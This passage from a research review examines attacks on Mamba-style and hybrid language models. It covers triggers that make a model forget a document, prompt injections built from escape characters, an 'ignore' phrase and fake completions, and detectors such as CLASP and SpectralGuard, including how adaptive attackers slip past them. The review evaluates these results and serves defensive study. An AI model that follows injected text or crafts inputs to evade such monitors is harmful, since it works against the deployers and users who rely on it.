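The derivation doesn't prove that a whole model will forget, because it covers only one layer and Mamba-2.8b has 64, each with its own state. Mamba layers also have a path that carries the current token around the state, and Le Mercier and colleagues say that theory alone can't determine how much this weakens the attack.

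The first test compared two states of the model's first layer, one reached after reading an ordinary text followed by six added tokens and the other after reading only those six tokens. If the six tokens had completely erased the earlier text from the state, the two states would point in the same direction and have a similarity of 1. The best result in 100 runs was 0.997. This is close to complete erasure, but it leaves a difference of about 8 per cent of the state's length, which could still carry some information.

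### A memory test built from paper abstracts

To measure forgetting in the model's answers, Le Mercier and colleagues built a benchmark called RoBench-25 from the abstracts of 120 NeurIPS 2025 papers, which are too recent to be in the models' training data. Each abstract has one question whose answer is "true" and one whose answer is "false", 240 in total. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and a person and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked them.

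Each prompt contained a target abstract, the attacker's text (the trigger), six unrelated abstracts, and a question about the target abstract, in that order. The seven abstracts alone took up about 1,800 tokens, close to the 2,048-token training length of Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b.

Le Mercier and colleagues wrote seven triggers in plain language, without using the models' weights. Some told the model to disregard what it had read, and others imitated a system message or an answer the model had supposedly already given. Some prompts began with a warning to ignore any instruction to forget, while others included a reminder just before the question that named the target abstract without repeating its contents.

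Guessing would give the right answer half the time, so the benchmark uses a skill score:

score = (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5

Negative scores count as zero. A model that answers 75 per cent of the questions correctly scores 0.5, the expected score if it reliably answers half the questions correctly and picks answers at random for the rest.

Mamba-2.8b was not good at the task even without an attack. The last column below averages six of the seven triggers because the seventh had a scoring problem.

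| Instructions in the prompt | Score without a trigger | Accuracy without a trigger | Average accuracy with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 62.1% | 53.8% |
| Reminder at the end | 0.275 | 63.8% | 57.4% |
| Warning at the start | 0.192 | 59.6% | 55.9% |
| Both | 0.208 | 60.4% | 55.4% |

Without a trigger, the warning lowered accuracy and the reminder raised it. Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that the warning acted as extra noise in an already long prompt. But the differences are tiny. Each accuracy in the third column comes from 240 questions, so the model answered six fewer questions correctly with the warning and four more with the reminder.

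The attacked prompts give clearer support for the reminder, which raised average accuracy on them by 3.6 percentage points. The warning also helped on these prompts when it was the only instruction, but it reduced the reminder's benefit when both were present. These results don't justify leaving warnings out of system prompts in general, especially because Mamba-2.8b is a base model.

### How large the effect is

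Across all seven triggers, Mamba's score fell by an average of about 63 per cent in prompts with neither instruction and about 40 per cent in prompts with the reminder. The newest version of the paper gives a single figure of 62 per cent. An earlier version gave 71 per cent for prompts with the reminder, although the scores in its table showed a drop of about 54 per cent.

The 63 per cent drop in prompts with neither instruction makes the damage sound larger than it was, because it is a percentage of a low score. Accuracy on those prompts fell from 62.1 to about 54.5 per cent. Before the attack, Mamba did about as well as someone who knew the answers to 24 questions in 100 and guessed the rest, and the attack reduced that number to nine.

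The effect is nevertheless unlikely to be chance. Across all four versions of the prompt, Mamba answered 61.5 per cent of 960 questions correctly without a trigger, well above guessing. Five of the seven triggers reduced this by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points, and each reduction was statistically significant after correction for testing several triggers. The other two reduced it by less than 2 points, which could have been chance.

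One of those two triggers had originally seemed the most powerful, with a score of zero in every version of the prompt. Le Mercier and colleagues later found that when a trigger had a certain pattern of punctuation, the scoring program cut off the first letter of the model's answer, so "True" became "rue" and counted as wrong. Mamba had given a valid answer every time, and its corrected accuracy was 59.7 per cent. The program also truncated answers from Llama and SmolLM3, two families of attention models, on which the trigger had no real effect.

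The error also skewed an automated search for stronger triggers. The search tested 146 texts on Mamba and favoured those with low scores, so it kept returning to the faulty punctuation. Le Mercier and colleagues excluded 38 texts for this reason, some of them harmless in meaning.

The most effective of the remaining 108 reduced accuracy from 59.2 to 51.7 per cent, a loss of 7.5 points. This is probably an overestimate, because the lowest of many noisy results is usually low partly by chance. Prompts with the reminder and no trigger scored 63.8 per cent in the main experiment, but the search's baseline was 59.2 per cent for what appears to be the same set-up. This 4.6-point difference is as large as many of the effects attributed to individual triggers.

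### Whether transformers resist the same texts

The main comparison is with Pythia-2.8b, the attention model that matches Mamba-2.8b. The triggers didn't reduce Pythia's score, and the paper reports an average improvement of 41 per cent. But without a trigger, that score was only between 0 and 0.06, depending on the instructions, so it had little room to fall. The 41 per cent improvement is about one percentage point of accuracy.

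Scores near zero are also biased upwards. The benchmark counts results below 50 per cent as zero but keeps those above it, so chance variation can only raise the average. A model guessing at random on 480 questions, the number used for each Pythia score, would average about 0.02. We therefore can't tell from Pythia's scores whether attention protects a model from these triggers.

To answer this objection, Le Mercier and colleagues added SmolLM3-3B, an attention model of similar size. It scored 1.000 without a trigger and averaged at least 0.996 with each trigger. This shows that an attention model with a high initial score can resist all seven texts.

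SmolLM3-3B differs from Mamba in more than its memory, though. Its developers trained it to follow instructions, and a model that has learned to answer questions about a document may ignore stray text that confuses a model trained only to continue text. It also scores perfectly without a trigger, so a trigger could make it less certain of its answers without changing any of them.

Le Mercier and colleagues say they know of no open, instruction-tuned Mamba of comparable size. Codestral-Mamba, which Yarden and colleagues used, would be a larger candidate. The matched transformer and Mamba-2 model from Waleffe and colleagues would allow a comparison without instruction tuning, and both may be strong enough to score well above chance.

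A stronger trigger, which contained a special end-of-text token, reduced the recurrent model Mamba-2.8b, the attention model Pythia and the hybrid model Jamba to guessing. Three instruction-tuned attention models resisted it. Models often see this kind of token between unrelated documents during training, so they may have learned to ignore what comes before it. Le Mercier and colleagues accept that this trigger probably exploits more than the recurrent state. They also now attribute Mamba's score of zero with the token alone to the scoring error.

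### Mixed results on Mamba-2

Mamba-2 retained even less of the abstracts than Mamba. With the reminder and no trigger, its score was 0.117, equivalent to an accuracy of 55.8 per cent. Three of the seven triggers reduced the score to between 0.058 and 0.075, one made almost no difference, and three raised it, in one case to 0.267. If these texts reliably erased the state, none should have more than doubled the score.

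Le Mercier and colleagues then ran an automated search for triggers on Mamba-2, and 37 of the 95 texts they tried brought the score down to zero. Chance alone is unlikely to produce that many zeros, although many of the texts were slight variations on one another, so their results were not independent. The scoring error didn't affect these tests.

They describe this as a total collapse, but Mamba-2 had little accuracy to lose. A fall to zero here is a drop in accuracy from about 56 per cent to between 46 and 50 per cent. The results suggest that Mamba-2 is vulnerable to some texts, but they don't show what such an attack would do to a model that had remembered most of the document.

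The successful texts shared a format in which the model appeared to have already given an answer. This format mattered more than what the texts meant. Some contained no instruction to forget, and one harmless remark in the same format reduced the score to 0.017.

### Whether the information really leaves the state

The trigger's format also mattered on the original Mamba. A trigger that imitated an answer saying the earlier content had been deleted lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, and a version saying the content had been kept lowered it by 5.4 points. Greetings and unrelated everyday sentences left accuracy between 57.5 and 59.2 per cent, close to the baseline of 59.2.

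Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that Mamba isn't simply following an instruction to forget, which seems right, but their result also fits an explanation without erasure. Mamba-2.8b is a base model, so it continues whatever kind of document the prompt resembles. A fake answer in the middle of the prompt might change the kind of text it predicts next, so that it makes less use of an abstract its state still holds. The comparisons with Pythia and SmolLM3-3B can't rule this out, because Pythia recalled so little to begin with and SmolLM3-3B is instruction-trained.

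Accuracy under attack was several points higher with the reminder, which named the abstract but did not repeat any of its contents. The reminder could not restore facts that the trigger had erased, so the improvement also suggests that some of the information had survived and that the reminder helped the model use it.

With full access to the model, Le Mercier and colleagues optimised triggers that overwrote the first layer's state even more completely, with similarities above 0.998. Most of these did less damage on RoBench-25 than the seven triggers written in plain language. Overwriting the first layer's state is therefore not enough to make the model forget, and the experiments don't show directly what the states of the other 63 layers held.

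Le Mercier and colleagues explain this by proposing a second stage in the middle of the network. They measured the size of the output of each block (layer) at the token immediately after the trigger. In blocks 28 to 37, larger outputs went with lower benchmark scores. The correlation was strongest in block 29, at −0.97 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The average output size there was 9.5 without a trigger and between 9.8 and 12.1 with one.

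The correlation of −0.97 seems to depend on the scoring error. The published scores for prompts with the reminder reproduce it only if the misjudged trigger keeps its original score of zero. With the corrected score, the correlation is about −0.1. Without that trigger, it is −0.94, but from only seven data points. The misjudged trigger produced the largest output and barely reduced accuracy, so a large output is not a reliable sign of forgetting.

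A further experiment gives some evidence that the middle blocks play a role. Le Mercier and colleagues optimised texts to produce a large output in block 29, without trying to overwrite the first layer's state. The most effective text reduced Mamba's score to 0.117, lower than six of the seven plain-language triggers did. They point out that changing the text may also alter many other things inside the model. To isolate the cause, they would have to keep the text fixed and change only the activation in block 29.

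RoBench-25 also measures only the recall of facts from a document. None of these tests measured whether a model still obeys a deployer's rule at the top of the prompt after a trigger. If a trigger erased such a rule, a reminder after the untrusted text could restore it. A lost document would be harder to restore, because the software would have to feed it to the model again.

### Screening documents with CLASP

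A deployer could also screen documents before the main model reads them. *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) describes a detector that uses a separate copy of Mamba. The detector records activations from 26 of that copy's blocks at every token, and a classifier built from decision trees estimates whether each token belongs to an attack. If any token scores high enough, CLASP flags the whole document.

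The test data were 2,483 résumés averaging 1,268 tokens, chosen because job applicants have an obvious reason to manipulate a hiring system. Each résumé appeared in three versions: one unchanged, one with one or two attack texts inserted at random positions, and one with harmless texts of similar form in the same positions. The harmless texts were meant to stop the classifier from reacting to unusual formatting alone. There were 15 attack texts and 15 harmless ones.

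Le Mercier and colleagues tested the detector on attacks it had seen in training and on unfamiliar ones. In the easier test of unfamiliar attacks, they left one of the 15 texts out of training at a time. In the harder one, they sorted the texts into three groups of similar structure and left out a whole group. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the reported precision and detection rates, given that one document in three contained an attack.

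| Attacks in the test | Attacked résumés detected | Harmless résumés flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 99.4% | 0.4% |
| One text left out (average) | 96.3% | 1.1% |
| First group left out | 93.5% | 2.4% |
| Second group left out | 98.7% | 1.1% |
| Third group left out | 82.6% | 9.2% |

Detection remained useful for unfamiliar kinds of attack, but false alarms rose steeply for the third group. False alarms matter because real attacks are likely to be much rarer than in the test. If a company screened 100,000 résumés and 100 of them contained familiar attacks, CLASP would catch about 99 of the attacks and also flag about 400 harmless résumés. At the rates for the third group, it would catch about 83 and flag about 9,200 harmless résumés.

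In deployment, a detector might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary résumés, because half of the harmless documents in the test contained text made to resemble an attack. But it could also perform worse, because Le Mercier and colleagues report each result at the threshold that worked best for that test, and a deployed system would have to choose its threshold before knowing what the attacks looked like.

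CLASP's most frequent mistakes involved semicolons, dashes, the pronoun "I", and words such as "system" and "answer". Some of these may reflect an applicant's writing style or first language. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review every flagged résumé. The detector needs less than 4 GB of graphics memory and processes 1,032 tokens per second, so a typical résumé takes a little over a second.

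It is less certain that CLASP detects memory loss itself. Its developers trained it on texts they had labelled as attacks, not on measurements of what the model forgot in each résumé. They used RoBench-25 to confirm that the 15 attack texts were harmful, but at least two are of types whose zero scores on Mamba were later found to be scoring errors. CLASP may only recognise wording and formats common in attacks. This would still help against prompt injection, where attackers often use the same kinds of text to introduce their instructions, but it would give less protection against an unfamiliar text that did erase the state.

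Le Mercier and colleagues did not test CLASP against an attacker who knew about it. They acknowledge that such an attacker could use the published detector to refine a text until it passed. They also expect CLASP to work on other kinds of documents without retraining, but have tested it only on résumés.

### Monitoring survival factors with SpectralGuard

If an attack works by making survival factors small, as the theory of hidden state poisoning suggests, a monitor could detect it more directly by raising an alarm when those factors drop. *SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) tests this idea, mostly on a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. For each token, the monitor calculates the largest survival factor in a layer, which in Mamba equals the spectral radius that gives the method its name.

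Bonetto reports that an attack using the model's weights reduced the average survival factor from 0.98 to 0.32, and that accuracy on reasoning prompts fell from 72.3 to 19.8 per cent. In a separate experiment, he left the input unchanged and capped the factor at 0.99 in a single layer, which reduced accuracy from 100 to 2 per cent. This supports the claim that memory depends on high survival factors, but the cap may also have disrupted the model in other ways, because the model had never trained with one.

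The paper reports that, before the attack, the model solved 61.3 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and 48.0 per cent of the programming tasks in HumanEval. These scores are implausibly high for a base model with 130 million parameters, so the large drops after the attack are weak evidence of how much an attack could damage a real system.

The detection test used 250 ordinary prompts from Wikipedia and, as attacks, 250 prompts with shuffled words. A version of SpectralGuard that monitored one layer detected 70 per cent of the attacks but also flagged 67 per cent of the ordinary prompts, so it was little better than flagging at random. The version that combined measurements from all 24 layers detected 98 per cent of the attacks and flagged 6 per cent of the ordinary prompts.

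Scrambled text is a poor substitute for a fluent sentence hidden in a document, because a classifier might achieve these results by recognising disorder. The test also gives little evidence of how often the classifier would flag harmless but irregular text, such as tables or code. When Bonetto tried a similar procedure on GPT-2, an attention model, both the internal measurements and a control that used only the prompts' words separated the two sets perfectly. He concludes that the wording was enough to tell the sets apart and treats the comparison as inconclusive.

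He also tested attackers who knew how the monitor worked. When they kept the factor in the monitored layer close to normal, the one-layer version detected only 30 per cent of the attacks and flagged 32 per cent of ordinary prompts. In a test using 200 prompts, the full version still detected 80 per cent of attacks that imitated normal measurements across many layers, and it flagged 10 per cent of ordinary prompts. An attacker who can try repeatedly would need only one undetected attack to work.

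Bonetto argues that evading SpectralGuard weakens an attack, because keeping survival factors high also preserves the memory the attack was meant to destroy. This holds only if small survival factors are the sole cause of forgetting, which he presents as an assumption with some experimental support. State collapse and interference between stored items can also make a model lose track of earlier text. An attacker who filled the state with confusing material might cause either one while survival factors stayed high, and SpectralGuard might not detect it.

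Bonetto also compared SpectralGuard with a monitor based on activation size, the kind of signal that Le Mercier and colleagues found in blocks 28 to 37. The monitor detected 51 per cent of the attacks and flagged 5 per cent of ordinary prompts. With equal numbers of attacks and ordinary prompts, about 91 per cent of the flagged prompts should have been attacks, but the paper gives 62 per cent. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the comparison can't show which signal is better.

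### Threats and defences without a direct test

*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in State-Space Models* (Parmar, 2026) proposes several attacks. In one, an attacker fills up the state by flooding the model with unpredictable text until it loses earlier information without any visible sign. Another uses a hidden trigger whose effect appears only thousands of steps later. Both are plausible given how a fixed state works, but the paper lists the experiments on them as pending.

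In one of his completed pilot experiments, targeted changes to genetic sequences pushed the state beyond a set tolerance at 51.9 per cent of steps, compared with 8.6 per cent for random changes. In another, his direct changes to the state altered the output 156 times as much as random ones did, although a form of regularisation removed this effect completely. Neither pilot used a short text to make a language model forget, so the paper offers only untested possibilities for this kind of attack.

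*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* also lacks a test of this kind for its Mamba-based detector, because its experiments used a jailbreak benchmark. "Contraction" in the title means that the influence of earlier input shrinks with every update. This can limit how long a hostile text affects the state, but it also shortens the memory of useful text. That is acceptable for a separate detector, but not for a model that has to follow a system prompt through a long conversation.

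## Prompt injection compared across matched models

Hidden state poisoning aims to make a model forget. A prompt injection also gives the model a new task, so researchers can measure its success by whether the model carries out that task. In *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*, Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested nine models and found that neither fixed-state memory nor attention was consistently safer. Le Mercier and colleagues compared a hybrid model with two attention models and concluded that fixed-state layers make injections more effective, but their figures only weakly support this conclusion.

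### Why the models have to match

Models from a single developer can differ widely in how well they resist injection. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that hides instructions in material that AI agents read, reports attack success rates of 26.3 per cent on GPT-5, 12.6 per cent on GPT-5.4 and 8.4 per cent on GPT-5-Nano, all from OpenAI. A gap of that size between a fixed-state model and an attention model from different developers would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of memory.

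Injection rates also vary with model size. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models and found that small ones followed injected instructions 4.2 per cent of the time and large ones 1.2 per cent. A small fixed-state model could therefore look vulnerable next to a large attention model even if its memory made no difference. As with jailbreaks, a weak model can also look safe. Some models in that study had low rates only because they failed to produce a usable answer.

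Training matched models from scratch is expensive, so Llewellyn and colleagues looked for published models that were already similar. They compared models with the same training data, which is useful to a developer choosing an architecture to train. They also compared models with similar mathematical ability, which is more relevant to a company choosing a finished model.

The nine models fall into three groups by training data:

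| Training data and size | Attention | Fixed-state | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, 2.7–2.8 billion parameters | Pythia, Transformer++ | Mamba, Mamba-2 | Mamba-2 with attention |
| RefinedWeb, 7 billion | Falcon-7B | Falcon-Mamba-7B | None |
| Undisclosed Llama data, 3 billion | Llama-3.2-3B | Llamba-3B | None |

Transformer++ has a more modern design and training recipe than Pythia. Llamba-3B is a Mamba-2 model distilled from a Llama transformer, meaning it was trained to imitate that transformer.

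An effect that appears in all three groups is less likely to come from one developer's training methods, but some groups are better matched than others. The five models in the Pile group share a dataset, a tokenizer and a training length of 300 billion tokens. Llamba, by contrast, was trained to imitate another model, while Llama-3.2-3B was trained mostly on text.

### Four attacks, with 25 runs per prompt

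Llewellyn and colleagues took four attacks from Garak, an open tool that scans language models for security weaknesses:

- **Terminal codes.** The prompt tries to make the model output raw control codes, which can disrupt the software that processes its answer.
- **Repeating a word.** The prompt asks the model to repeat a word forever. Some models eventually drift into other text, which may come from their training data.
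- **Translation.** The prompt asks for a French translation, but also contains an instruction to output something else.
- **Invented packages.** The prompt asks for help with JavaScript, and the attack succeeds if the model recommends a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker could then publish malicious code under that name.

Llewellyn and colleagues classify all four attacks as prompt injection. Only the translation attack involves conflicting instructions, so it is the most relevant to whether a model would keep following its system prompt.

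The researchers ran every prompt 25 times on each model because the answers vary at random. Suppose four similar prompts produce 30 successes in 100 runs. Under the paper's statistical model, there is then a 90 per cent probability that the true success rate lies between about 23 and 38 per cent, a range called the 90 per cent credible interval. If each prompt ran only once and one of the four attempts succeeded, the interval would be 8 to 66 per cent, too wide for most comparisons.

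### Why similar prompts need grouping

Repeated runs don't correct the bias in a prompt set that overrepresents one idea. If an attack has ten prompts, eight might reword the same idea while the other two each use a different one. If the eight succeed 90 per cent of the time and the other two succeed 10 per cent of the time, the plain average is 74 per cent. Counting each idea once gives (90 + 10 + 10) / 3, or about 37 per cent.

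Llewellyn and colleagues let a program find the groups. A small language model first converts each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a clustering method merges the prompts with the most similar lists. All prompts in a group share one success rate. If a group has r runs and s successes, its estimated rate follows the distribution

Beta(1 + s, 1 + r − s)

and the overall rate for the attack is the plain average over the S groups:

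p = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_S) / S

The method estimates S, the number of groups, from the results. It starts from the assumption that S is about half the number of prompts, tries many values, and gives more weight to those that fit the results better. The final interval therefore includes uncertainty about how many distinct ideas the prompts contain.

To check the method, Llewellyn and colleagues held back some prompts and predicted their results from the rest. Grouping improved the predictions for all four attacks on both Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b. The largest improvement was on terminal codes, where many of the prompts were nearly identical. But the comparison method assumed that every prompt had the same chance of success, so some of the improvement may come from letting the success rates differ.

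The paper's appendix lists 39 groups of translation prompts, several of which look almost the same, so the grouping method probably still counts some ideas more than once. The overall rate is an average over the groups in the test, so the interval doesn't cover kinds of attack that the prompts leave out.

### Results by attack

Neither kind of memory came out ahead on every attack:

| Attack | Matched by training data | Matched by mathematical ability (middle of the range) |
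|---|---|---|
| Terminal codes | Mamba slightly more vulnerable in the Pile group; Falcon-Mamba more vulnerable than Falcon-7B | Llamba much less vulnerable than the others |
| Repeating a word | Attention models generally more vulnerable, except Transformer++ | Llamba much less vulnerable than the others |
| Translation | Attention models generally less vulnerable, except Transformer++ | Models with Mamba-2 layers most vulnerable |
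| Invented packages | Attention models generally less vulnerable, except Transformer++ | Llamba more vulnerable |

Some of these differences are small. On terminal codes, Mamba-2's result was less certain than Mamba's because its interval was harder to separate from those of the other models. On the repeated word, Pythia was only marginally more vulnerable than the rest of its group.

Transformer++ is the main reason to doubt that memory explains the results. It has the same kind of memory and the same training data as Pythia, yet it was relatively resistant to the repeated word and relatively vulnerable to the translation and package attacks, so something other than memory or data must have caused the difference. Llewellyn and colleagues point to its training recipe and model specification, which are closest to those of Llama-3.2-3B, and leave the question to future work.

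Transformer++ is arguably also a better match for the Mamba models than Pythia, because the same group published it alongside them on Hugging Face. If so, the comparison that best isolates memory in the Pile group is the exception to the general pattern. The claim that attention protects against the translation attack then depends more on Pythia, whose developers used a different recipe, and on the two less closely matched pairs.

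Another weakness of the repeated-word result is that the scoring program didn't check whether the output contained training data. It counted an attack as successful if the output contained anything other than the repeated word or a refusal, so harmless nonsense would count as a leak. The higher rate for attention models may therefore reflect a tendency to produce unrelated text more than it reflects a risk to private data.

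### Matching by mathematical ability

For the second comparison, Llewellyn and colleagues tested the same nine models on several sets of mathematics questions, from elementary to college level. Mathematical ability was only weakly related to vulnerability, and most of the clear differences between architectures were among models with middling scores.

Llamba had the most uneven results. It was much more resistant than comparable models to terminal codes and the repeated word, but less resistant to the package attack. It was also more resistant to the repeated word than Llama-3.2-3B, with which it was paired by training data. Distillation seems to change a model's weaknesses without removing them, although the evidence comes from only one distilled model.

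Falcon-Mamba was the best of the nine models at mathematics. It had average resistance to most attacks but the worst resistance to terminal codes. A company that needed mathematical ability might reasonably choose it if the company's software removed control codes from the output.

Matching models by ability does not isolate the effect of memory well, though it does answer a practical question. If a fixed state makes a model worse at mathematics, matching pairs it with an attention model that is weak for another reason, such as smaller size or less training. Mathematics scores are also a poor measure of the skills these attacks depend on. Two models with equal scores may differ in how well they translate French, and a model that can't translate may be more likely to copy whatever else is in the prompt.

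### What short prompts can test

The prompts in this study are too short to put much strain on a fixed state. Most of the translation prompts are a sentence or two long. At this length, Pythia's cache and Mamba's state are similar in size, and an instruction has little time to fade from the state.

If fixed-state models really are more vulnerable to the translation attack, forgetting over distance is therefore unlikely to be the reason. They might handle two competing instructions differently than attention models do, or the difference in vulnerability might come from training. The repeated-word attack does produce a long text, because the model's output keeps growing, but Llewellyn and colleagues did not measure whether vulnerability depended on length.

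Most of the models were also base models, which may continue a translation prompt instead of translating. The attacker's sentence already appears in the prompt, so a model that repeats its input could count as compromised without having followed any instruction.

None of the four attacks used a long series of harmful examples, so the study provides no evidence about many-shot jailbreaking. Researchers could use its method to test this by varying the number of examples, running every prompt repeatedly and grouping examples on the same subject, so that fifty versions of one request would not count as fifty separate tests.

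### Jamba and Llama on Open-Prompt-Injections

Le Mercier and colleagues tested more capable models that can follow instructions. They compared Jamba-1.7-Mini, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid in which most layers have a fixed state, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They chose these Llama models because Jamba's developers had compared an earlier version of Jamba with models of the same sizes.

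The test came from Open-Prompt-Injections, a benchmark in which the model is given a task and the data for that task contains an instruction to do a different one. To save computing time, Le Mercier and colleagues used three of its seven datasets, which cover sentiment analysis, spam detection and duplicate sentences. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more successful attacks.

The plain attack contains only the new instruction. The other versions put something in front of it: escape characters such as line breaks, a phrase telling the model to ignore what came before, or a fake completion, which imitates an answer to the original task so that the task seems finished. The combined attack uses all three. The table gives the average score and standard deviation for each:

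| Attack | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.490 ± 0.117 | 0.403 ± 0.117 | 0.272 ± 0.179 |
| Escape characters | 0.565 ± 0.089 | 0.467 ± 0.113 | 0.388 ± 0.169 |
| Ignore phrase | 0.612 ± 0.122 | 0.498 ± 0.062 | 0.142 ± 0.154 |
| Fake completion | 0.713 ± 0.160 | 0.380 ± 0.096 | 0.398 ± 0.142 |
| Combined | 0.743 ± 0.165 | 0.510 ± 0.073 | 0.165 ± 0.174 |

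The combined attack scored 0.253 higher than the plain attack on Jamba, 0.107 higher on the smaller Llama, and 0.107 lower on the larger Llama. Le Mercier and colleagues treat this difference as a measure of what hidden state poisoning adds to an injection, because the added text resembles the triggers they use for poisoning. They conclude that the fixed-state layers make Jamba more vulnerable, even though it also has attention layers and was trained to follow instructions.

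### Whether the fixed state explains the difference

Jamba's higher score on the combined attack is consistent with this theory. But Jamba also scored highest on the plain attack, which has no added text to erase the state, so its training against injections may have been less effective in general. The three models come from two developers and differ in size, data and instruction tuning, any of which could also affect how they respond to the added text.

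Le Mercier and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the fall in the larger Llama's score is not evidence that attention resists poisoning. The ignore phrase alone cut the score from 0.272 to 0.142, and the combined attack includes that phrase. Safety training may have taught this model to treat such a phrase as a warning sign. Jamba's training may not have, and that difference in training would produce a large gap between the models on the combined attack, whatever kind of memory they had.

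The fake completion gives a better comparison because it leaves out the ignore phrase. It multiplied the larger Llama's score by 1.463 and Jamba's by 1.455, so the attention model was just as sensitive in relative terms. In absolute terms, Jamba's score rose more, by 0.223 compared with 0.126. The two measures give different results because the models started from such different scores, and the theory of hidden state poisoning does not specify which to use.

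The smaller Llama's score fell by 0.023 with the fake completion. The change in score therefore differed by 0.149 between the two attention models, but by only 0.097 between Jamba and the larger Llama. Because the two Llamas differ by more than this despite having the same developer and the same kind of memory, the gap between Jamba and either of them is weak evidence about the effect of memory.

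The spreads are also wide. Suppose each score is an average over nine independent pairings, with each of the three datasets used as the original task and as the injected one. Jamba's rise of 0.253 would then be about 3.8 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. But it would exceed the smaller Llama's rise by only 1.8 standard errors of the difference, slightly below the usual threshold of about two. Comparing the models pairing by pairing could be more precise, because all three faced the same tasks.

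Another problem is that similar text did not seem to make Jamba forget. On RoBench-25, the memory test built from paper abstracts, Jamba scored at least 0.992 with each of the seven plain-language triggers, so a fake completion may not have erased the original task either. The attention layers could in principle recover a fact when prompted for it while the fixed-state layers still pushed the model towards the newer instruction, but the experiment did not test this.

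A simpler explanation applies to any architecture. A fake completion makes the first task look finished, so the next instruction looks like a new request. Le Mercier and colleagues note that earlier research had found the combination of a fake completion and an ignore phrase highly effective against several attention models, including GPT-4. The success of such an attack on Jamba is therefore not specific evidence that its fixed state is responsible.

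In their later paper on CLASP, Le Mercier and colleagues generalize these findings into a table of qualitative ratings, without a new comparison. They rate vulnerability to an injection preceded by a poisoning trigger as medium for attention models and high for both pure fixed-state models and hybrids. The rating for pure fixed-state models is an extrapolation, because the Open-Prompt-Injections test did not include one. They also rate hybrids' vulnerability to plain injections as low, although the plain attack scored 0.490 on Jamba.

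Jamba's high score matters to a company that uses the model, whatever the cause, and screening documents for fake completions would be sensible. To find the cause, researchers could inject a new task into matched, instruction-tuned models, with and without a fake completion, and then ask each model what its original task was. If a model followed the attacker but could still name its original task, it would not have forgotten the task, and the cause would have to be how it chose between the two instructions.

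## Models that mix fixed-state and attention layers

Jamba followed injected instructions more often than two Llama models did, but none of the plain-language triggers made it forget a document. Its few attention layers may explain why it didn't forget. Many large models that use fixed-state layers today are hybrids like Jamba, so how much weak recall matters in practice depends on how well the attention layers compensate for it.

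### Which models are hybrids, and in what proportions

NVIDIA builds its Nemotron 3 models mostly from Mamba-2 layers and mixture-of-experts layers. Mixture-of-experts layers process each token separately, so they carry no information between tokens. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company's overview, says that only "a select few" attention layers remain, because their caches grow with the text and slow the model down. The smallest model, Nemotron 3 Nano, has 52 layers: 23 Mamba-2, 23 mixture-of-experts and 6 attention, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026).

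The table compares it with five other hybrids. The figures for Jamba and RecurrentGemma follow from the layer patterns in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025). The figures for Nemotron-H, an older NVIDIA model, come from *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026). The figures for Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 come from *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026).

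| Model | Fixed-state layers | Attention layers | Fixed-state layers per attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | 28 | 4 | 7 |
| Nemotron-H | 24 | 4 | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 | 6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 26 | 12 | 2.2 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 36 | 36 | 1 |

Falcon-H1 is a parallel hybrid: each of its 36 layers runs a Mamba-2 unit and an attention unit side by side and adds their outputs. The other five are sequential hybrids, in which each layer is either fixed-state or attention. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Zamba, another hybrid, saves parameters by reusing a single attention block at several depths. Qwen3.6-27B has the same ratio of fixed-state to attention layers as the small Qwen3.5 model.

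Even a few attention layers add a great deal of memory on long prompts. The largest Nemotron model has 108 layers and accepts up to a million tokens. From the dimensions in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), each of its Mamba-2 layers has a state of

256 × 64 × 128 = 2,097,152 values,

while each attention layer adds

2 × 2 × 128 = 512 values

to its cache for every token. That is a tenth of what a layer of Pythia-2.8b stores per token, and it takes 4,096 tokens for one layer's cache to match one layer's state. At a million tokens, though, the cache of a single attention layer holds 244 times as many values as the state of a single Mamba-2 layer.

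### What happens when researchers switch the attention off

Michalak and Abreu tested how much hybrids rely on this cache by switching off attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They used Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two sizes of RecurrentGemma. Each model had to find a piece of information in up to 4,096 tokens of irrelevant text, and the test covered 100 combinations of the text's length and the information's position. All three models scored zero when every head was off while they wrote their answers.

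Giving the models the document and question twice did not help, although it had helped pure fixed-state models in Arora and colleagues' tests. Michalak and Abreu suggest that the fixed-state layers in a hybrid don't develop even the imprecise "fuzzy memory" of a pure Mamba model. This is plausible, because these layers trained alongside attention layers that could do the lookup. If so, the fixed-state layers can do little to compensate when a hybrid's attention fails.

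Michalak and Abreu report that about 15 per cent of the models' attention heads were enough for nearly perfect retrieval, which in Jamba means 5 of the 32 heads in each attention layer. The exact threshold is unclear, because they also report that Jamba's accuracy dropped to zero at 6 heads per layer.

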